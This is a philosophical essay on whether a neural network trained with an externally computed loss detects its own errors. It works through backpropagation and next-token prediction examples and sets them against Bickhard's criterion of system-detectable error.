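# Whether learning from an externally computed loss is error detection by the learner

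## How a network is trained and where its error is computed

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, and training means adjusting those values until the outputs suit some purpose. Usually a program does this. It compares the network's output with a stored answer, calculates the difference, and changes the values to reduce that difference. People often describe this as a network learning from its mistakes, but that description leaves open whether the network detects any mistake or whether the mistake exists only for the program and the people who wrote it. This question matters to philosophers such as Mark Bickhard, who holds that a system can represent the world only if it can detect its own errors.

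In everyday talk about error, people group three things together: where the error is computed, what the result changes, and where the standard for calling an output wrong comes from. When a cook tastes a soup, finds it too salty and adds water, all three are in one place. Network training spreads them across separate pieces of software.

### The parts of the apparatus

A network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that measures its strength. A unit multiplies each value it receives from other units by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple function to the sum before passing it on. A forward pass is one run from input to output, during which the weights don't change.

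In supervised training, the most familiar kind, the trainers also need a set of examples that pair each input with the output they want, called the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a network that sorts pictures of faces into male and female. The input units receive the brightness of each pixel, and the target is the sex of the person pictured. After each comparison of the output with the target, all the weights move slightly in the direction that would bring the output closer to the target. The supervision comes from this "external set of examples", as the encyclopedia calls it.

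The comparison yields a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the target supplied by the training program. From the loss, the program computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Each derivative measures how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation is the standard method for computing the gradient, and the optimiser is the routine that uses it to change the weights. The training harness is the program around the network that supplies data and targets, computes the loss and gradient, and applies the weight changes.

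Raschka's *A typical training loop in PyTorch* shows the usual arrangement in a few lines of code. The network receives only the input data, while a separate loss function receives the network's outputs and the targets. Another command runs the backward pass, which stores the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, according to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. A further command makes the optimiser adjust the weights using those derivatives.

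The word "error" acquired this sense fairly recently. In *Loss*, a history of the notion, Campolo (2025) traces it from astronomy, where an error was the distance between a measurement and an unknown true value. Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958, redefined it as the difference between a machine's response and the response its trainers desired. This later sense requires the right answer to be available before training starts. Campolo nonetheless describes the gradual reduction of error in training as "self-directed", which is fair in that no person sets the weights by hand, but does not establish which part of the apparatus directs the process.

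### One training step in full

The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and computes its output y by multiplying the input x by it: y = wx. Let the input be 2 and the weight 0.5, so that the forward pass gives y = 1. The training set pairs this input with the target 3. A common loss for numerical outputs is half the squared difference between output and target:

L = ½(y − 3)² = ½(1 − 3)² = 2.

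To find out how the loss depends on the weight, the harness multiplies two rates of change. The loss changes with the output at the rate y − 3 = −2. The output changes with the weight at the rate x = 2. The product is −4, and the minus sign means that raising the weight would lower the loss. The optimiser multiplies the derivative by a learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1:

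new w = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9.

If the network is given the same input again, the output is now 1.8 and the loss is ½(1.8 − 3)² = 0.72. Further steps move the weight towards 1.5, where the output equals the target and the derivative is zero.

| Quantity | Value | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | 2 | In the harness's data, and passed to the network |
| Weight w | 0.5 | In the network |
| Output y | 1 | Produced by the network, and passed to the loss function |
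| Target | 3 | In the harness's data only |
| Loss | 2 | In the harness, as the result of the loss function |
| Derivative | −4 | In storage that the harness keeps for each weight and the forward pass never uses |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | In the optimiser |
| New weight | 0.9 | Computed by the optimiser, written into the network |

The loss, the target and the derivative affect the network's later forward passes only by changing the weight.

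If the target is −1 instead of 3 and nothing else changes, the forward pass is the same, with input 2, weight 0.5 and output 1. The loss is also the same, since the output again misses by 2. But the derivative is now +4, so the optimiser lowers the weight to 0.1. If the target were 1, the derivative would be zero and the weight would not change. An observer who could inspect every unit and weight during the forward pass, but not the harness's data, could not tell whether the output was too low, too high or exactly right.

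### The backward pass

Hidden units lie between a network's input and output, and the training set contains no targets for them. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) showed how to compute the derivative of the error with respect to the weights leading into these units. They defined the total error as half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs, over all output units and training cases, and computed its derivatives in two passes. The forward pass computes the state of every unit. The backward pass starts at the output, with the difference between the actual and desired values, and works towards the input one layer at a time.

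A chain of two weights shows the principle. Multiplying an input of 2 by a first weight of 0.5 gives a hidden value of 1, and multiplying that by a second weight of 2 gives an output of 2. If the target is 3, the loss changes with the output at the rate 2 − 3 = −1. The derivative for the second weight is this rate times the hidden value, or −1 × 1 = −1. The first weight affects the output only through the second, so its derivative also includes the second weight as a factor. It is −1 × 2 × 2 = −4, where the first 2 is the second weight and the other is the input. In a network with many connections, the derivative at a hidden unit is the sum of such products over all the connections leading out of it.

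The backward pass uses the network's own weights and the unit values stored during the forward pass. This complicates the view that the error stays wholly outside the network. How a given mismatch changes an early weight depends on the later weights, so two networks that miss the same target by the same amount will generally change in different ways. But the pass starts from a difference that cannot be computed without the target, and it is carried out by a separate computation that uses the weights and stored values, not by the units running in reverse. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that the procedure, as it stood, was not a plausible model of learning in brains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is far from clear whether brains have the reverse connections that something like backpropagation would need.

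The optimiser can do more than a single multiplication. Rumelhart and colleagues already used a version in which each change carries over part of the previous one, so the optimiser has to store the previous changes separately from the weights. They also added up the derivatives over all the training cases before changing any weights. Practitioners now usually add up or average the derivatives over a smaller batch of examples, so a weight change rarely results from one particular mistake.

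### Predicting the next word

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, works like the toy example but gets its targets from a different source. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the token that came next, and calls this self-supervision. The "self" refers to the text and does not mean that the network checks its own work.

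Take their example of the words "So long and thanks for", which continue in the corpus with "all". Suppose that a network partway through training gives "all" a probability of 0.2. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token:

L = −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61.

If the probability had been 1, the loss would have been zero. The network computes a score for each token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that when softmax is combined with cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability minus its target value, which is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. The derivative at the score for "all" is therefore 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If the network gave "the" a probability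 of 0.5, the derivative at its score would be 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. A step against the gradient raises the score for "all" and lowers the scores for the other tokens.

The calculation then goes from the scores back into the network, as before. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) shows that multiplying the vector of differences between probabilities and targets by the network's output weights gives the gradient at the last hidden layer. In the equivalent formulas in *From Projection to Prediction* (2025), the target appears only as an indicator, which is 1 for the token that appears in the data and 0 for any other. Everything else in those formulas comes from the network's own probabilities, hidden values and weights. The target contributes very little information at each position, but it determines which score should rise. If the corpus had continued with "the", the same forward pass would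 have given derivatives of 0.2 at "all" and −0.5 at "the".

After the harness has computed the loss for "all", it gives the network the true text up to and including "all" and has it predict the next token, regardless of which token the network had ranked highest. This is usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). The correct token therefore does enter the network as input, one position later. But the harness computes the −0.8 from the loss function's comparison of the network's earlier output with the token on file, without using anything the network may do with the correct token after receiving it.

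Two further stages usually follow. In instruction tuning, the trainers use the same cross-entropy loss on instructions paired with suitable responses. The last stage, preference alignment, often uses reinforcement learning, in which the network's output is rated with a number called a reward, and there need not be a correct answer. Many reinforcement learners also predict future reward, and part of their training signal, the temporal-difference error, comes from comparing these predictions with what follows.

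### What the loss value does, and what the loss function does

The harness computes a loss of 2 in the first example and about 1.61 in the second, but neither number goes into the weight change. The optimiser uses the −4 in the first example and the derivatives that follow from the −0.8 in the second. *Taming the Cross Entropy Loss* (Martinez and Stiefelhagen, 2018) makes the general point that the value of the loss has no effect on training, because backpropagation uses only its gradient. Adding 100 to every loss would therefore produce exactly the same network.

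In the toy network, a batch can have a nonzero loss and still leave the weight unchanged. If the batch pairs the input 2 with the targets 3 and −1, each case has a loss of 2, for a total of 4, but the derivatives are −4 and +4, which cancel.

Engineers watch the value to see whether training is going well, and another part of the harness may stop the run when the value no longer falls. Martinez and Stiefelhagen held back 5,000 training images and measured errors on them only to choose the point in training at which to report their results. Such errors guide decisions about the network but do not enter its weight updates.

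The choice of loss function determines which output counts as best. If the targets 3 and −1 are equally common for the same input, the best output under squared error is their average, 1, which the network already produces. Under a rule that counts every inexact answer as one full error, 1 would always be wrong, while either 3 or −1 would be right half the time. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) states the general result that the optimal prediction for a given input is the average target under squared error and the most probable target under the all-or-nothing rule. Whoever chooses the loss also decides whether mistaking a leopard for a cheetah is a smaller error than mistaking it for an elephant.

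Designers make such choices for practical reasons. In one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues treated the error as zero whenever a unit that should be on had an activity above 0.8, or one that should be off had an activity below 0.2, so that the network would not need very large weights. To protect against wrong labels, Martinez and Stiefelhagen altered cross-entropy so that the derivative shrinks when the network gives the labelled answer a low probability. In one version of their formula, the −0.8 of the language example would become roughly −0.31, with the same network, output and target. They tested the altered loss on small images in 100 categories. When they replaced the labels of 80% of the training images at random, accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy fell from about 68% to about 20%; with the best setting of the altered loss, it was about 30%. Neither loss identifies the bad labels.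 Ordinary cross-entropy applies the same formula to random and correct labels, and the altered loss gives less weight to every case where label and output disagree strongly, including those where the label is right.

### After training

When a network goes into use, its operators normally freeze the weights. The system still runs the forward pass, but it no longer uses targets, a loss function, a backward pass or an optimiser. If the toy network has reached a weight of 1.5 and a user enters 4, it returns 6. If the user needed 8, the output is 2 short, but the running system does not compute that error, and it will return 6 the next time someone enters 4. The operators may collect such failures and train the network on them later, and some systems continue training while in use. Either way, someone has to run a harness again and give it a source of targets or rewards.

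Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees and then tested it on the other four, which it completed correctly. The experimenters could tell that the answers were correct because they had the trees. The network produced them by a forward pass, and it would have produced wrong answers in the same way.

Unlike the toy network, a language model in use adds each token it generates to the text that it takes as input for the next. Anything the user writes also joins that text, so a complaint that the last answer was wrong can change the next one. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as in-context learning, in which the context and the activity of the units change but the weights do not. They add that worked examples in a prompt can improve a model's performance even when the answers in them are incorrect, and that the benefit seems to come mostly from showing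 the task and its format.

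## Error for the system and error for an observer

When the trained toy network returns 6 to a user who needed 8, the error is observer-relative, meaning that it exists only by a comparison that someone outside the system makes or could make. An error for the system has an effect that the system itself can use in what it does next or in how it learns.

### Bickhard's criterion

Many philosophers agree that a representation must be capable of being wrong. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard adds that the system that has the representation must be able to detect such errors. He calls this the criterion of system-detectable error and gives two reasons for it. Nothing can be right for a system unless it could also have been wrong for that system, and an error that the system cannot detect cannot guide its actions or learning.

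Bickhard mainly argues against the idea that a representation is a state that corresponds to something in the world. On this view, a state in an animal's brain represents cows because cows reliably cause it. But a horse on a dark night may cause the same state, and it is hard to say why that counts as a mistake, since the state might just as well represent "cow or horse on a dark night". The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that horses can trigger the state only because cows do, whereas cows would trigger it even if horses never did. Bickhard's reply works even if Fodor is right. Someone applying Fodor's test must already have access to the cows, the horses and the state in the animal's brain, and the animal does not. Bickhard makes the same objection to accounts that ground error in evolutionary history.

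Bickhard's standard example is a frog that sees a fly, flicks out its tongue and eats. Some activity in the frog's brain is usually described as representing the fly. If a pebble sets off the same activity, an observer can say that the frog has mistaken a pebble for a fly. To discover this itself, the frog would have to compare what its fly detector ought to respond to with what is there, and it has no separate way of finding out what is there.

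Bickhard therefore takes the activity to indicate instead that the frog can now flick its tongue and eat. The indication links an available action to an internal state that the action should lead to. The state has to be internal because the theory is meant to explain representation, so it cannot assume that the frog already represents outcomes in the outside world. After the flick, the frog either enters the indicated state or does not, and either result can influence what happens next in the frog. In *Levels of Representationality*, Bickhard imagines a small pebble tossed in front of the frog. The frog flicks its tongue and fails to eat, and could discover from this that the indication was wrong. The failure could also start a suitable learning process, if the frog had one. The frog might then come to respond differently to pebbles, though it would still not represent flies as flies.

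The indication also depends on conditions that the frog doesn't represent, such as something edible being within reach. A failure shows that at least one of these conditions did not hold, but not which one. Snapping at a pebble might leave the frog in much the same state as snapping at a fly that escapes at the last moment.

Fodor himself credited frogs with less. Bielecka and Miłkowski's *Representationalism and Rationality* quotes his remark that frogs have no way of telling flies from "bee-bees", the small pellets fired from air guns, whereas people who make a mistake can recover from it. Part of the disagreement disappears once the error is specified. Both philosophers deny that a frog can detect that something was not a fly. Whether it can detect that eating failed depends on which internal state the tongue flick should lead to, which is a question about frog physiology. If that state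 is having swallowed something, a pellet produces it as well as a fly does, and no error arises for the frog. If the state depends on nourishment, the pellet fails to produce it.

### The argument from learning

Bickhard and Campbell (1996), in *Topologies of Learning and Development*, argue that anything that learns must be able to detect error. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Learning requires a change inside the system. A single stored image of a chair is not enough for recognising chairs, because the system also has to sort new cases, and learning to sort them differently changes what it is prepared to do.
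2. Such a change is appropriate only after an error. A system that changes while it is succeeding may undo whatever made it succeed, and it has no information about what needs changing.
3. The error has to trigger the change, so information about it must be functionally available within the system. An error that only an onlooker could identify would trigger nothing.
4. A system can have such errors only if it produces outputs and then receives inputs that depend on them. If it merely receives and sorts inputs, it has no way to distinguish an input that signals a mistake from any other input, because nothing it did led to either.

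From this they conclude that the errors a system can detect are errors in its expectations that a certain output will lead to certain inputs, and then that only such expectations can be representations for the system. The second conclusion assumes that a system must be able to falsify its own representations, which is Bickhard's criterion again. Someone who rejects the criterion can still accept the four steps as an account of learning.

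The second step is the weakest, because a runner who wins every race can still benefit from changing her stride. Bickhard and Campbell acknowledge in a footnote that errors of efficiency complicate the point. The step holds only if "error" includes any shortfall that the system can register. They also simplify by treating errors as all-or-nothing. They note that when a system's states lie at measurable distances from one another, an error can be large or small, and its size gives the learning process more information.

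The fourth step leaves open that a system without outputs can change. Such a system may come to reflect statistical patterns in its inputs, and Bickhard and Campbell allow that someone might call this a form of learning. They object that its designer must have fixed in advance every way it responds to those inputs.

### Availability without awareness, and signals from outside

An error can be functionally available to a system that is not aware of it. Bickhard and Campbell state that "for the system" means accessible to the system's own processes, and that this requires neither awareness nor a representation of the error. Bielecka and Miłkowski cite experiments in which people learn to hold back an action in response to masked signals, which are presented so that people do not notice them. Bielecka and Miłkowski take this as evidence that people can learn from error without conscious access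 to it.

According to Bickhard and Campbell, the error signal must also generally come from outside the system or subsystem that made the error. They argue that if a system could already tell acceptable results from unacceptable ones without feedback, it could keep processing until it reached an acceptable one and would not need to learn.

This brief version of the argument is too quick, because recognising a right answer is often much easier than producing one. For example, anyone can see that a safe is open without knowing the combination. Bickhard and Campbell discuss such cases in another footnote, where they say that one part of a system may generate attempts while another part tests them against a goal. The generating part then gets the test result from outside itself, although both parts belong to the same system. They add that this kind of learning cannot go beyond the criteria already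 built into the testing part.

Whether a signal comes from "outside" therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the learner. The same signal is external to the part that generates attempts and internal to the larger system. An objection to network training would fail by this standard if its only ground were that the loss is computed outside the network, since Bickhard and Campbell expect error signals to come from elsewhere.

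### Pain and other built-in signals

Pain seems to give a simpler account of error. A child who touches a hot stove feels pain and learns to leave it alone. The pain is a signal supplied by evolution, and it marks the action as a mistake whatever the child expected. One might then suppose that an error is anything that triggers such a signal, and that even a system without outputs could learn from an error.

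Bickhard and Campbell accept that evolution or a designer can build error signals into a system. But they reject the idea that pain could signal error in a system that does nothing, asking what would cause the pain and what it would show to be wrong. They also reject the idea that every error has a dedicated signal, because not all learning depends on reward or punishment.

In their general account, an error occurs when a system produces an output and receives an input that it is not organised to handle, and this encounter is enough to start a learning process. In an automaton, a machine that moves from state to state by fixed rules, the trigger might be an input for which it has no rule, or a loop that never ends. Nobody has to mark these conditions as errors beforehand. Pain is a special case, which works as an error signal because the system cannot process it without starting to change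 its own organisation.

On this account, what a signal does in the system matters more than what people call it. If a sensor on an injured horse sends readings only to a vet's screen, the vet can use them to learn about the injury, but they make no difference to the horse. When a nerve signal makes the horse stop putting weight on the injured leg, the horse is using the signal in its own activity. The horse did not choose what counts as an injury in either case.

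An odd consequence of the account is that an unexpectedly good result also counts as an error if the system is unprepared for it. Bickhard and Campbell can accept this, because the system's expectation has failed.

### Mechanisms that could detect an error

A person can check a portrait's accuracy by comparing it with the sitter. Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, uses the example of a picture to explain why a system cannot check its internal representations this way. The system has access to what they represent only through those same representations, so it needs an indirect sign that something is wrong and an additional mechanism that responds to the sign.

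Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, uses an imaginary self-driving car to describe two such mechanisms. The car carries a groove shaped like the track, and a rudder that slides along the groove turns the steering wheel. The groove works as a map, and if its shape is wrong, the car runs into the walls. One mechanism, which Gładziejewski calls action-failure detection, uses sensors on the car's sides that send a signal each time the car touches a wall. After a certain number of touches, a detector stops the car and starts a search for a better map.

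The alternative, predict-and-compare, uses a miniature car that drives through a miniature track before the real drive begins. The system stores the distances to the walls that the miniature car's sensors measure. On the real track, a comparator measures the difference between the actual distances and the stored ones. Suppose the stored distance at a bend corresponds to 40 centimetres on the real track and the real car's sensor measures 15. If the comparator's threshold is 20, the difference of 25 stops the car and restarts the search. The car has not hit anything yet, so the comparator can respond to a wrong map earlier than a collision detector can. Neither mechanism has to represent that the map is wrong. Gładziejewski requires only a reliable indicator that makes the car respond when the map is wrong.

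However, neither mechanism identifies the cause of a mismatch. A dirty sensor could produce the same 25-centimetre difference as a bad map. Facchin notes that inferring a false representation from a failed action assumes that failures occur because representations are incorrect. Bielecka and Miłkowski mention other causes, including badly chosen means and outside events that interrupt the action. A map can also be wrong without producing a mismatch, if its only errors concern a stretch the car never reaches.

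Krystyna Bielecka proposes another model in her book *I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019), in which a system can recognise an error through a lack of coherence among its representations. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, her chapter with Miłkowski, further concludes that if a mechanism that represents something contains an error-detection mechanism, or interacts with one, then the truth or falsity of the representation has causal effects. The words "or interacts with" allow the detector to be outside the mechanism whose error it detects.

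Bielecka and Miłkowski illustrate the difference between this and ordinary feedback with the Watt governor, a device that kept steam engines running at a steady speed. The governor responds when the engine runs too fast or too slowly. They call this kind of discrepancy detection "non-semantic" because the governor doesn't track whether its own measure of the speed is accurate. A more advanced controller could compare two or more independent speed indicators. If the indicators disagreed, at least one must be wrong, and the controller could adjust to that.

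Two indicators can also agree and both be wrong. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a commentary on Bielecka's book, argues that apparent counterexamples do not undermine the principle that coherence is a guide to truth. But coherence can be a guide to truth and still mislead in a particular case, and a system that checks only for consistency will then find no error.

Prediction and consistency checking are similar. The self-driving car compares two internal signals, one from its model and one from its sensors, and a mismatch is an inconsistency between them. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, simulated a small neural circuit that works in a similar way. Some of its units become active when an expected property is missing, and others when an unexpected property is present. If the circuit has identified white grains as salt and they turn out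 not to taste salty, these error units inhibit the unit that stands for salt. In both the car and the circuit, the mismatch affects the system's own later activity. If the car's comparator only wrote its results to a file, engineers could use the file to find the errors, but the mismatches would not change how the car drove.

### A thermostat

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 compares the two values and switches the heating on. Because the result of the comparison changes what the thermostat does, one could say that it detects an error under the broad definition of error for the system. What it has detected is that the room is too cold, not a mistake in its own operation. It exists to respond to cold rooms, and so far it is working as it should.

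Bickhard points out that a thermostat works only if the heater can replace heat as fast as the room loses it and the switch can keep up with the temperature as it crosses the set point. He calls these conditions functional presuppositions and says they are not "in" the thermostat. Suppose someone leaves a window open in January and the room stays at 17 degrees, below the set point. The heating stays on, just as it would if the room were slowly warming up. The householder can see that the heating has failed to warm the room, but the thermostat has no state that corresponds to this failure.

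This would change with a small addition, if the controller also had a timer and a second heater, and switched to the second heater when the temperature had not risen by a degree within an hour. The failure of one procedure would then lead the system to try another. This comes close to what Bickhard regards as the minimum for representation, which is a system with a goal and several ways of pursuing it, where the results of earlier processing indicate which way suits the present conditions. The goal can be just a set point. Failure to reach it is an internal condition that can switch the system to a different procedure or start a learning process.

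Even the improved controller can detect only some errors. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the sensor may read 20 degrees while the room is at 16, and the heating will stay off. The timer does not help, because the reading already matches the target. A second sensor across the room would reveal the discrepancy, but one next to the same lamp would not. A claim that a system detects its own errors is therefore incomplete until it specifies which ones. Bielecka and Miłkowski set a stricter criterion than Bickhard and would probably still describe the version with the timer as non-semantic, since it never checks whether its temperature reading is accurate.

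### Errors that an animal never discovers

A walker mistakes a piece of rope in the grass for a snake, goes another way and never finds out what it was. If misrepresentation required actually detecting the error, she would not have misrepresented the rope, which can't be right. Animals must make many such mistakes, and critics can use them to argue that the criterion is too demanding.

The criterion can be met without actual detection, however. Bickhard writes that error must be "at least potentially detectable", and in *Levels of Representationality* he adds that detection need not be infallible. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, who use the example of the snake and the rope, say that the person must be able, at least in principle, to recognise the mistake later. The walker meets this condition because, in taking the rope for a snake, she expects that it could move and bite, and she could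 have found by going closer that it did neither. Bickhard also requires only that the information about the error be available, whatever the system does with it.

This reply depends on what "potentially" covers. An engineer could add a second sensor to any thermostat, and if that counted as the thermostat's own potential, the criterion would exclude almost nothing. The more sensible reading holds the system's organisation fixed and varies only its circumstances and behaviour. On that reading, the walker meets the criterion, the thermostat fails it with respect to the lamp, and the frog fails it with respect to flies as such. Fatal mistakes are harder to accommodate, because an animal that eats a deadly plant may not live long enough to use any signal. Bickhard's criterion can cover this case only if it applies to the general type of indication, which could have failed harmlessly on another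 occasion, and need not be met every time.

Sceptics have long argued that nobody can detect representational error, because one can only check representations against other representations. Bickhard replies that, if they were right, neither animals nor machines could use representations to pursue goals or learn new representations. He concludes that a theory that makes error undetectable must have misdescribed representation. His reply persuades only those who already accept that goal pursuit and learning involve representations of this kind.

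Gładziejewski discusses a related worry, that his conditions for representation would exclude too many theories in cognitive science. He accepts that they are restrictive, but replies that at least two existing theories satisfy them, both of which hold that the brain compares predicted signals with actual ones. He is not entirely consistent about how strict the conditions are. He introduces them as jointly sufficient and not individually necessary, but later writes that a genuinely representational mechanism needs the means to detect error.

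Facchin objects that the conditions are too easy to meet. He argues that some simple detectors meet all of them, including error detection, but do not function as representations. If he is right, showing that a system detects its errors does not establish that it represents anything. One therefore need not decide whether a neural network has representations before asking whether it detects its errors.

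### Three separate questions

Where an error is computed, what it can change and where its standard comes from are separate questions. For the cook who tastes the soup, the answers are much the same, but in a school examination they can differ. An examiner in a distant office marks the scripts. If the office returns them, the pupils can see where they went wrong and revise. If it sends the head teacher only an average, the same marks can change the school's plans, but no pupil can learn from her own mistakes. In both cases, the same office computes the marks and the examination board sets the same standard. Computing an error inside a system doesn't guarantee that the error can change the system either, as the self-driving car with the unread file of results shows.

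| Case | Where the computation takes place | What the error reaches | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog's tongue flick fails | In the frog | The frog's further activity, and its learning if it has a suitable process | The internal state that the flick should lead to |
| Child touches a hot stove | In the child's nervous system | The child's behaviour and learning | Evolution, which built in the pain signal |
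| Thermostat in a cold room | In the thermostat | The heating | The householder who chose the setting |
| Lamp next to the sensor | Nowhere, until someone checks with another thermometer | The person who checks | The actual temperature of the room |
| Examination scripts returned | In the examiner's office | The pupils | The examination board |
| Toy network in training | In the training harness | The network's weight, by way of the optimiser | Whoever supplied the target and chose the loss |

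Bickhard's criterion mainly concerns where the error signal goes. He and Campbell expect the signal to come from outside the part that erred, so where the error is computed does little to determine whether the learner detects it. Bickhard also cares about the source of the standard. He wants success and failure to depend on whether a process helps keep the system in existence, without reference to an observer or to history. Someone could accept his view of detection but reject his view of the standard.

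The error affects the toy network only by changing its weight, so it is unclear whether the error counts as reaching the network. Bickhard holds that connectionist nets fail his criterion. Whether training can change that verdict depends on whether an error becomes available to a system by altering it.

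## The argument that a training loss is not error detected by the network

When the optimiser raises the toy network's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, it does so because the output was too low. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that the network has detected anything. The argument for that denial has four premises:

1. A system detects an error only if the error is functionally available to it, meaning that the system can use it in its further activity or learning.
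2. The loss comes from comparing the network's output with a target, and the training harness holds the target.
3. The network receives neither the target nor the loss as an input. The harness changes the network's weights from outside.
4. A process that uses an error to change a system does not thereby make the error available to that system.

Therefore the network does not detect the error that the loss measures.

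Premise 1 states only a necessary condition, so people who think that detection also requires awareness can accept it. Premises 2 and 3 describe the training setup, and anyone can check them against the code. When the toy network's target changed from 3 to −1, nothing in the forward pass changed, as expected if the network never receives the target. The error could then become available to the network only through the weight change, a possibility that premise 4 rules out. Most of the disagreement is therefore about premise 4.

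Under teacher forcing, a language model does receive the correct token one position later, though too late to affect the loss for that prediction. For language models, then, premise 3 should be that the network doesn't receive the target as part of the comparison that produces the loss. The argument leaves open whether the network makes some comparison of its own when the token arrives.

### Who holds which part of the argument

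The first premise comes from Bickhard and Campbell's argument about learning. Bickhard also denies that connectionist nets can detect a different kind of error, a mistake about what their inputs correspond to. He compares nets with transducers, devices such as light sensors that turn one kind of signal into another. Both sort inputs into classes, though evolution or engineers produce transducers and trainers produce nets. Neither can detect such a mistake, he writes, because "neither one takes anything to be on the other end of its inputs". His discussion of nets mentions training but not the loss.

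The network that sorts faces into male and female shows how the two denials differ. Suppose a trainer mistakenly labels a picture of a woman as male. If the network outputs "female", the loss is high even though the output is correct. If the harness reported this loss to the network, the network could use its disagreement with the label, but it still could not find out who was in the picture. Bickhard's denial could therefore be true even if premise 3 were false.

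One of Bickhard's examples does bear on premise 4, although he uses it against Fodor's account of misrepresentation. A cell has a receptor that evolved to respond to a transmitter, a molecule that carries signals between cells. A poison that mimics the transmitter binds to the same receptor and triggers the same activity. A biologist who can identify both molecules can say that the cell has responded to the wrong one, but Bickhard holds that the cell's activity represents neither molecule for the cell. Similarly, the mislabelled picture changes the face network's weights by the same rule as a correctly labelled one.

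Bickhard and Campbell come closer to discussing training. They hold that passive systems, meaning those with no outputs, cannot learn, even if they are connectionist, citing Bickhard and Terveen's *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (1995), a book-length criticism of both fields. Their reason is that nothing a passive system does affects its later inputs. By this reasoning, a network in ordinary supervised training is passive in the respect that matters, even though it has outputs, because the harness picks the next example without regard to the last output. The face network receives the same next picture whether it answers "male" or "female".

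Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to stating the argument. They start from enactive theories, which treat perception as something an organism does through active engagement with its surroundings. They ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria for success come from the system itself. In their view, supervised learning meets neither condition. They write that "correctness is determined only by comparison to human-provided labels", and that a model has no access to whether its output succeeded unless it receives an external signal.

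These statements support premise 2 and part of premise 3. They do not settle premise 4, because training supplies an external signal, which the harness passes to the optimiser. Rafiee and Sutton do not discuss whether changing a model's weights counts as giving the model access to that signal.

Rafiee and Sutton's comparison with control systems helps to explain what they think supervised learning lacks. A control system, such as a thermostat, adjusts its behaviour according to how far it is from a set target. They credit these systems with an ongoing, graded assessment of success, even though someone else chose the target. They don't credit supervised learning with one, although its standard also comes from outside. The relevant difference is that a control system's deviation from its target affects what the system does next. This supports premise 3's emphasis on what reaches the network.

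Rafiee and Sutton apply their conclusion to large language models too. They acknowledge that these models learn by predicting the next token, without separate labels, but argue that the models are still imitating patterns in text that people produced. This is a fair account of pretraining, since the text supplies the targets. They also make a much stronger claim, that language models cannot evaluate their own outputs without "outsourcing evaluation to external signals", but offer no experiment to support it. A model in use can take its own earlier answer as input and produce a judgement of it, and researchers can test how often such judgements are right. The argument about the loss does not depend on the results of these tests, because it concerns only the error computed in training.

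Sam Ringer made a parallel claim about reinforcement learning in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. Ringer argues that reward is a number the training process uses to change the model's parameters. The model does not receive this number, although people often talk as if it gets reward the way a dog gets a biscuit. With "loss" in place of "reward", this is close to premises 3 and 4. It also blocks the common inference that a model wants reward because training raised its reward. Similarly, a drop in a network's loss during training does not show that the network has any state concerned with its loss.

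The parallel is not exact. A reward need not measure distance from a right answer, so a low reward need not indicate an error. Designers can also include the reward in a model's input, and then the title of Ringer's post would be false of that model. Rafiee and Sutton write of reinforcement learners "receiving rewards" and using them to evaluate their behaviour, which is the wording that Ringer criticises.

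### Two pupils and a flock of sheep

Suppose a pupil writes that seven times eight is 54, and her teacher marks the answer wrong and writes 56 next to it. The teacher had the right answer and made the comparison, so the equivalent of premise 2 is true of the pupil. But premise 3 is false of her, because the correction reaches her through her eyes. She can memorise 56, look for the same slip in her other sums, or tell the teacher that he has misread her handwriting. The argument therefore correctly excludes her case.

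A designer could put a network in a similar position. Suppose the trained toy network, with its weight of 1.5, has a second input that receives the shortfall in its last output, and it adds this amount to its next output. The user enters 4 and the network returns 6, but the user needed 8, so the harness sends the network a shortfall of 2. If the user enters 4 again, the network returns 6 + 2 = 8. This is a poor design, because the shortfall is now zero and the third answer will be 6 again. Still, the second output depended on the error in the first, and no weight changed. Premise 3 is true of most networks because of how engineers connect them to the harness, so it need not be true of every network.

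Suppose another pupil makes the same mistake but never sees a mark. While she sleeps, a technician compares her answer with an answer sheet, works out how each connection in her brain contributed to the 54, and adjusts the connections slightly. After several nights of this, she writes 56. Premises 2 and 3 are both true of her, yet it seems wrong to say that she detected her mistake. Nothing she did on the day of the test could depend on her answer being wrong, and the adjustments only gave her a tendency to answer 56. If the answer sheet had been misprinted with 57, the same procedure would have given her a tendency to answer 57.

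This case is the best support for premise 4, but part of its appeal may come from features that don't matter. One is that the pupil is asleep and unaware of what is happening, since functional availability does not require awareness. A typist whose brain registers a wrong keystroke and slows down the next one without her noticing is as unaware of her error as the sleeping pupil, but her error affects what she does next. Lack of awareness is therefore not what prevents the pupil from detecting the mistake.

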